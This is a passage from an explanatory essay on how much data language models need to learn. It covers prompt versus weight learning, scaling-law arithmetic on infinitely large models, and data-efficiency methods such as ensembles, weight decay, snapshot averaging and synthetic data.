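Everything the model learned about Kalamang or a new game was in its prompt. If a developer clears the prompt, the model loses that knowledge. To make it permanent, the developer has to change the weights, which takes more than showing the model a text once.

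Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of invented people. A model could learn to reproduce a biography and still be unable to answer questions about the person. It could answer reliably only if its training text had stated the facts in several different ways.

This suggests a remedy for small collections of text, which Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested in *Synthetic continued pretraining* on documents totalling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 to pick out the people, places and ideas in each document and write new passages about how these relate. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the originals. They then continued pre-training Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on the new text and asked it questions about the original documents without showing them to it.

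Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the quantity of generated text doubled. With all 455 million tokens, the model achieved 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the documents available while answering, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Whether this is efficient depends on whether one counts the 1.3 million tokens that people wrote or the hundreds of times as many that the model trained on. GPT-4 is also stronger than Llama 3 8B, so its passages may have contained helpful knowledge that was not in the documents.

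### The same information in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, to compare the two ways of learning. They used invented facts so that the model could not have learned the answers in pre-training.

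One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training text always gave the name before the description, for example naming Daphne Barrington and then the film she directed. The model had to choose the right name from four when given only the description. It was right nearly every time with the whole dataset in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It scored so low because other celebrities' names had appeared after descriptions in training, and the model always preferred those names. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the weights held no trace of the right answer.

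The difference was smaller in a richer dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of real ones. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusions. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can also use the second fact to infer that an eagle is a bird. Learning from the prompt was still better overall, but it hardly helped when the model had only one fact about a category and had to infer the rest.

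In a preliminary experiment, the model had to learn a made-up procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. It again learned better from the prompt than from fine-tuning, especially with few examples. This matters because most of the other tests concern facts, while the dispute about sample efficiency is mainly about skills.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a model the training text in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of that text, and added these to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, this raised the fine-tuned model's score to about the level of learning from the prompt, and on some other tests it did better. All the information in the new text already followed from the old. As with the 455 million generated tokens, the developers improved learning by using more computation instead of new data.

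These experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words, which can confuse a model when they fill a long prompt. Lampinen and colleagues expect the pattern to hold for other models, because other researchers have found its separate parts in several of them.

### Why the prompt needs fewer examples

Next-token training may explain this. If a training sentence gives a director's name and then the film, the update makes the film more likely after the name, but the loss does not require the name to become more likely after the film. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look back at all of it when answering the question, and can use it in either direction. It learned to do this in pre-training, from a vast number of texts in which earlier passages helped to predict later ones.

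Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, support this account with evidence from grammar tests. They gave language models a store of examples from training text to use during the test. For each prediction, the system finds similar stored passages, looks up which words followed them, and combines this with the model's own prediction. They tested a small GPT-2 model trained on 50 million words and a larger one trained on web text, using sentence pairs from BLiMP and similar grammar tests.

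On subject-verb agreement, the small model was right 91% of the time for sentences with common words but only 60% for those with rare words. When it could look up examples in the store, it reached 90% and 76%. On relative clauses with rare words, the store raised the larger model's accuracy from 41% to 70%. The examples therefore contained useful information that training had not fully captured in the weights. Passages with the same grammatical structure helped most, while passages that were only similar in meaning helped little. Rare words remained harder than common ones in every test, so looking up examples can't make up for everything the weights lack.

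Liu and Kim relate this to a theory of human memory in which one brain system quickly stores particular experiences and another slowly extracts general patterns from them. A language model's prompt is somewhat like the fast system, and its weights are somewhat like the slow one. But people routinely move knowledge from the fast system to the slow one, so someone who reads a grammar book this week still knows some of it next month. Most language models do nothing comparable unless developers retrain them.

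The Kalamang experiments show that this contrast does not always hold. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters on roughly 1,200 sentence pairs from the grammar. When translating into Kalamang, it scored within 0.2 points of Gemini, which had the whole book in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a larger but more general model, scored only 18.5 after fine-tuning on the same sentences. The translation model had already learned to translate between about 200 languages. A model can therefore learn from few examples through fine-tuning when pre-training has prepared it for closely related tasks, as it had in the earlier experiments with film reviews and speech.

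Developers can't always put everything in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. A model that read all 1.3 million tokens of Yang, Band and colleagues' documents for every question would process 455 million tokens after 350 questions, as many as it needed for one pass through the generated text. Looking up only the relevant passages takes less computation, but it works less well for a skill that draws on a whole body of experience. *SIEVE* (2026) presents a method for updating a model's weights from written material and uses Kalamang as one of its tests, while *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to help models learn a new language from the prompt.

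### How much teaching a new skill needs

The experiments show that some new tasks don't need the hundreds of experts that Patel describes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A model can begin translating Kalamang from one grammar book and a modest set of translations, and Astra can play an ARC-AGI-3 game without a demonstration. In both cases, the model learns from about as much material as a person would use.

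But the model translates Kalamang only at a beginner's level, far below a professional's, and it loses what it has learned when the prompt ends. To give a model lasting skills, developers usually have to train its weights, and the evidence that learning takes a lot of data is strongest for this kind of training. Patel's claim is more plausible here, since a model may need many different examples of a principle before it can apply it to a new case.

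Even so, varied training data doesn't have to come from hundreds of people. Yang, Band and colleagues, and Lampinen and colleagues, used a model to generate varied text from a small amount of original text. This is easiest for facts and their logical consequences, which a model can work out from the text it is given. Experts are harder to replace for tasks like a securities filing or a difficult diagnosis, because a model that lacks the skill may not be able to write good examples or recognise bad ones. None of these studies varied the number of experts teaching a professional skill, so they don't test Patel's figure directly.

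## How far larger models and better training reduce the data needed

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, so some people argue that the human brain learns from so little data because it is so large, and that much bigger models could do the same. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and some estimates are higher. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts the leading models at about 5 trillion parameters, but replies that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

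### What an infinitely large model would save

Patel's figure comes from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens. The loss is lowest where shifting the budget either way would no longer help, which is at

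$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

There, the loss from limited size is $\beta/\alpha$ times the loss from limited data, so the two add up to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. If $N$ then grows without limit, the loss from limited size disappears. The model can reach the same total with a smaller amount of data, $D'$, for which

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

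The saving depends only on the exponents, and the original values of 0.34 and 0.28 give a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. Their corrected fit gives a factor of about 7. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fits a different web collection with both exponents set to 0.353, which also gives a factor of about 7.

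Enlarging a model from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would save less data than that. A model 20 times larger than the best size for its budget needs about 4.5 times less data, according to the original formula.

The saving is larger for models that are small relative to their training data. Some developers now train on about 2,000 tokens per parameter instead of 20. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, the formula gives a nearly 60-fold saving. That would still leave about 280 billion tokens, or 1,400 times the 200 million words that Patel estimates a person encounters by adulthood.

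These calculations assume that the model sees each text once, that the training method stays the same, and that the formula holds for untested sizes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide a budget, but that advice concerns models of ordinary size. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one collection of training runs, it predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the older formula's error, but it was barely more accurate on the most distant predictions. The true factor could therefore differ from 7 or 8.5, but it would have to be thousands of times larger to close the gap.

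The formula also measures only how well a model predicts text, which people do poorly. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern notes that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it does far worse on most other tests. So a model that reached a given loss with less text would not necessarily learn new skills as people do.

### Reading the same text again

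The simplest change to the training method is to use each text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. So four passes over 100 million tokens were nearly as good as one pass over 400 million. After four passes, the benefit of each further pass fell quickly.

With enough passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is known as overfitting. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted does not allow for this, and they left out most of the runs in which it happened. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for it in 2026. As Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, explain, the new formula takes $D$ to be all the tokens read, including repeats,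 and adds to the loss

$$P\,(R-1)^{\delta}\,\frac{N^{\kappa}}{U^{\gamma\kappa}}$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs, $U$ is the number of different tokens, and the remaining letters apart from $N$ are fitted constants. With one epoch, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the older one. With more, the penalty grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of text grows.

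This formula gives an infinite loss for an infinitely large model trained twice on the same text. Using a larger model and repeating the text can together reduce the data needed only if the training method prevents memorisation.

### Heavy weight decay and many models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studies how well a model can do with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. They first took the usual approach of training larger models for more epochs. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss on text kept out of training was about 3.75.

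They then increased the weight decay. This setting shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. A pattern that recurs throughout the text survives, while one that helps with a single sentence tends to fade. The usual value is 0.1. For their larger models, the best value was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With weight decay, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of epochs all tuned together, larger models were better again, and the loss followed

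$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43. The exponent is three times the 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so the benefit of size arrives sooner but also runs out sooner. By this fit, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the limit.

The next step was to train several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different text order, and to average their scores for each possible next token. Mistakes peculiar to one model then partly cancel out. Each model may also learn to use different clues in the text. Three models of 300 million parameters together beat the 3.43 limit for a single model of any size. The projected limit for infinitely many was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each model trained for more epochs with less weight decay. Models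 trained this way overfit more individually but complement each other better.

Kim and colleagues projected a loss of 3.17 for infinitely many infinitely large models. To turn this into a data multiplier, they trained models with the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the losses. According to the curve, the standard recipe would need about a billion tokens to reach 3.17, or 5.17 times 200 million. Making one well-regularised model infinitely large accounts for a factor of 2.29.

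The 5.17 multiplier comes from one extrapolation built on another. The best system actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75. Running five models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but a single model can keep most of the gain. A 300-million-parameter model trained on the original text plus text generated by eight models of the same size kept 83% of the eight models' improvement.

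A larger figure of 17.5 comes from mathematics. The researchers continued training Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies averaged together scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one copy trained with an earlier team's recipe on the full 73 billion tokens. But the 4 billion tokens don't include the large amount of data used in Llama's original pre-training. Part of the gain also came from ordinary tuning, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The abstract of the version published at the ICLR conference still gives the 5.17 figure but no longer gives the 17.5.

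### Snapshots from a single run

Training each model from scratch wastes computation on relearning the basics. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses less computation, developed by the research lab Q Labs, which also runs a contest called Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation, and the lowest loss on new text wins.

The method, q0, collects many models from one training run. It divides the run into cycles of two epochs. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the model away from its previous solution, and ends with a low one, which lets it settle into a new solution. Weight decay rises as the learning rate falls. At the end of every cycle, q0 saves a copy of the weights, called a snapshot. Two runs of 64 cycles give 128 snapshots that are individually good but differ enough to be worth averaging.

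From the ninth cycle on, the model also learns from its previous snapshot, which the researchers call chain distillation. After "The lion chases the", the text supplies only one right answer, perhaps "antelope". The snapshot supplies a probability for every word, including a fairly high one for "zebra", which tells the model which other words would have been reasonable. The training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{CE} + \lambda\,T^2\,\text{KL}$$

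where CE is the usual next-token loss, KL measures how far the model's predictions are from the snapshot's, $\lambda$ is 0.45, and $T$ is a constant that softens both sets of predictions. Removing this step raised the final loss from 3.003 to 3.028.

The third part is weighting the snapshots. A small program learns the weights from 132,000 tokens that no snapshot trained on. It often gives high weight to snapshots that are mediocre alone but right where others are wrong. When limited to eight snapshots, it kept only two of the eight that performed best individually.

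To calculate the multiplier, Mandal and colleagues compared their losses with those of standard models trained on up to 2 billion tokens using nanochat, an open-source training kit. The table shows the results on 100 million tokens. The first two multipliers come from applying the same method to the losses they report for ordinary training.

| Training method | Total epochs | Loss | Data multiplier |
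|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| One model, four passes | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models, averaged | 256 | 3.048 | 10.0 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12.0 |
| q0, scaled up | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Most of the often-quoted 12.9 can be reached without the new method, q0. A single pass already gets 2.3, because the Slowrun model is better suited to little data than the nanochat models are, and simply averaging eight models gets 10. The benefit of q0 is clearer in computation, since it matches those eight models with about 56 epochs instead of 256. The 12.9 is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because their baseline could already repeat its text.

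Using less text this way takes a lot of computation. Over 960 epochs, the models process 96 billion tokens in total, about 75 times as many as a standard model processes in one pass over 1.29 billion tokens, the amount of data q0 is said to match. The final system must also run many snapshots for each prediction. Distilling them into one model should solve that, but Mandal and colleagues did not try it.

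### When extra computation is worth it

Most developers can't search for the best settings at full scale, so they need rules for predicting them from small runs. Baron and colleagues, several of whom work at Q Labs, tuned models at 110 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of epochs. From these runs, they estimate that doubling the model's size raises the best weight decay by about 32%, doubling the number of epochs raises it by 58%, and doubling the amount of text lowers it by 45%.

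Earlier recipes kept weight decay fixed. Baron and colleagues found that, on 100 million tokens, such a recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, with $10^{19}$ operations, and that the loss rose with more computation. With the adjusted settings and several models averaged together, the loss was 3.27 for the same computation and under 3.20 for ten times as much. The drop of 0.15 from 3.35 to 3.20 means that the model is, on average, choosing among 14% fewer equally likely words.

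They also estimated when a second model becomes a better use of computation than a larger model or more epochs. The threshold is about $1.4\times10^4 \times U^{1.9}$ operations, where $U$ is again the number of different tokens. For 100 million tokens, this is $2.2\times10^{19}$ operations, which is within a university's budget but about 7,000 times what a single pass would take at the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

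For 10 trillion tokens, the same rule gives about $7\times10^{28}$ operations, or 2,300 times the computation of an ordinary single pass. The researchers fitted the rule to between 25 million and 400 million tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation. If the rule roughly holds, averaging several models won't be worthwhile at the largest scale for some time, because even if computation grows fourfold a year, a 2,300-fold increase takes between five and six years.

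### More computation for each word

A model can also do more computation on each token without having more weights that it could use to memorise the data. A looped transformer does this by passing its intermediate results through the same layers several times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) compared looped transformers with standard ones on 10 million and 100 million words.

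As standard models grew to 1.2 billion parameters, their loss on the training text kept falling. But with only 10 million words of training text, their scores on BLiMP and on predicting the last word of a passage stopped rising and then declined. Scores on COMPS kept improving with size over much of the range, perhaps because that test depends more on remembering facts. The best size therefore depends on what the model is for.

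Trained on 10 million words, a looped model with 27.6 million parameters averaged 46.2 on the three tests when it passed through its layers 16 times, against 45.1 for the best standard model. It did slightly worse with 32 passes. Trained on 100 million words, a looped model with 404 million parameters had a higher average score than a standard model three times its size. These gains are small, but the looped and standard models trained on the same text. The q0 model also loops, passing through ten of its 30 layers five times.

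Diffusion language models are trained on a different prediction task, restoring text in which a varying share of the words is hidden. Each pass over a sentence can hide different words, so the model should be able to keep learning from repeated text for longer. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* finds that their loss falls with size and data at about the same rates as an ordinary model's. Since the infinite-size factor depends only on those rates, an infinitely large diffusion model would save about as little data as an infinitely large ordinary one. For a given amount of computation, diffusion models also do best with a smaller model and 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. That is a drawback when text is scarce, unless repeated passes can supply the extra data.

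### Molecules, DNA and crystals

In some sciences, developers have little data, so cutting the amount needed by a factor of ten or 50 is valuable whether or not it teaches us anything about people. For example, researchers have published only about two million crystal structures, and simulating one can take hours on a supercomputer.

Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues applied Q Labs' method to three such fields in *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (November 2026). Their models learn to predict the next symbol in written descriptions of molecules, in DNA sequences and in files that list the positions of atoms in a crystal. The recipe is nearly the same for each, with 64 snapshots, chain distillation and looped layers. The molecular model has 12 different blocks of layers but runs ten of them three times, so it runs 32 blocks for every symbol.

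The established recipe in each field would need up to 56 times more data to match the result for molecules, and up to 24 times more for DNA and crystals. These figures have different baselines, so they don't show that molecules are easier to learn from than DNA. A small improvement can also produce a high multiplier. In one run on 20 million tokens of molecules, a single model with well-tuned repetition reached a loss of 0.6095, and the average of 64 snapshots reached 0.5935. When more data hardly lowers the baseline's loss, the baseline can need far more data to close even this gap of 0.016.

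The results on practical tasks are more convincing. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the molecular model beat NovoMolGen on all eight tasks of a standard benchmark, although NovoMolGen had about 350 times as much pre-training data. Some of those tasks have only about 1,500 labelled molecules. The DNA model matched a competitor, HybriDNA, with about 1/800 of the data. These comparisons are between whole systems, so differences in design and data quality may explain part of the advantage.

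Satheesh and colleagues ran tests on molecules, removing one part of their method at a time, and found that snapshots and loops mattered most. Loops became more useful as the dataset grew, while chain distillation helped most with the least data. A technique that works well on a small dataset may therefore contribute little on a large one.

### Training on artificial text

Developers can also generate training data automatically. In pre-pre-training, a model learns from artificial sequences before it trains on human text. Some sequences are nested brackets, such as "([()][])", in which every opening bracket must be closed. To predict the next symbol, the model has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader keeps track of a clause inside another clause. Other sequences come from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their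 neighbours. Each sequence uses a different random rule, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier steps.

Dan Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that pre-pre-training on 164 million tokens from cellular automata improved a 1.6-billion-parameter model's perplexity by 5.7%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. In October, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of these experiments in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the scale of the word representations' random initial values, which improved the ordinary model by 9.0% without artificial data. With this change, pre-pre-training no longer made a difference.

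With the starting weights tuned for both methods, artificial data still helped when the model was then trained on 50 million or 100 million tokens of human text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. A little built-in structure may therefore help a learner that gets only as much language as a child does, as defenders of innate knowledge would expect, but become redundant with more text.

In those tests, pre-pre-training added computation on top of normal training. When Stern and colleagues compared training with and without it using the same total computation, artificial data never improved the prediction of human text. Even when only 100 million tokens of human text were available, repeating them worked better than adding artificial data. One reason may be that models quickly forget what they learned from artificial data once they start training on human text. Mixing 5% artificial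 data into the whole run prevented this forgetting but did not clearly improve the final model. The largest test trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, a far larger scale than in most experiments on scarce data.

Synthetic bootstrapped pre-training, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates extra text from the collection itself. It finds pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write one when given the other. That model then writes new documents, which are added to the originals to train the main model. This makes use of connections between documents, which ordinary training ignores. Models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did better than models that repeated the originals. They got up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times more real text would have brought.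 The first few doublings of real text may bring most of that improvement, so the result isn't equivalent to having 12 times more text. Of these methods, this one has been tested nearest to the scale of a leading model.

How much data a method saves depends partly on where its generated text comes from. Yang and colleagues trained their text generator on the same collection, although they used a ready-made model to find the similar documents. Kim and colleagues' models also learned only from their original 200 million tokens and from each other. But if a leading model generates 100 million tokens of clear explanations for a small one, the small model benefits from the trillions of tokens used to train the leading model. That can be a sensible way to build a cheap model, but a comparison with a child has to include the leading model's training data as well.

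### Savings of tens and a gap of tens of thousands

If the multiplier of 12.9 held for leading models, a developer could replace 10 trillion tokens with about 775 billion, which is still nearly 3,900 times the 200 million words in Patel's estimate. With 100 million tokens, q0 does about as well as a standard model with 1.3 billion, but Chinchilla used over 1,000 times as many tokens as that standard model.

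Nobody has tested these recipes for scarce text on trillions of tokens. The best evidence on whether the savings would last comes from Kim and colleagues, who compared their recipes on four amounts of text, up to 1.6 billion tokens. Loss fell with more text at nearly the same rate for every recipe, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If that continues, the multiplier would stay constant, and a leading model would save the same proportion of data. Better recipes would then lower the curve without making it steeper, which agrees with Patel's view that people are on a different curve. But four points over an eightfold range are weak evidence about what would happen with thousands of times more text.

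Gwern thinks a much larger model could reach that different curve, and proposes training one with over 10 trillion parameters, perhaps 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words, with a learning rate that repeatedly rises very high. In small experiments on arithmetic, networks have first memorised the examples and then, after much more training under weight decay, switched to a rule that also works on new problems. Gwern suggests that the brain is large enough, and forgets enough, to make such switches for many skills.

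Kim and colleagues' fitted curve counts against this, because it predicts that a single well-regularised model would gain almost nothing from growing beyond a few billion parameters. But the curve is extrapolated from models with at most 1.4 billion, which may have been too small, or trained too gently, for the switch to happen. The q0 model has 18 parameters per token of text, whereas an adult has about 500,000 synapses per word heard or read. No one has trained a language model near that ratio. Gwern suggests starting with small models and the hardest arithmetic problems, and checking whether the new training method makes errors fall faster as data grows. If it does, that would be the first sign that larger models can improve more than the scaling laws predict.
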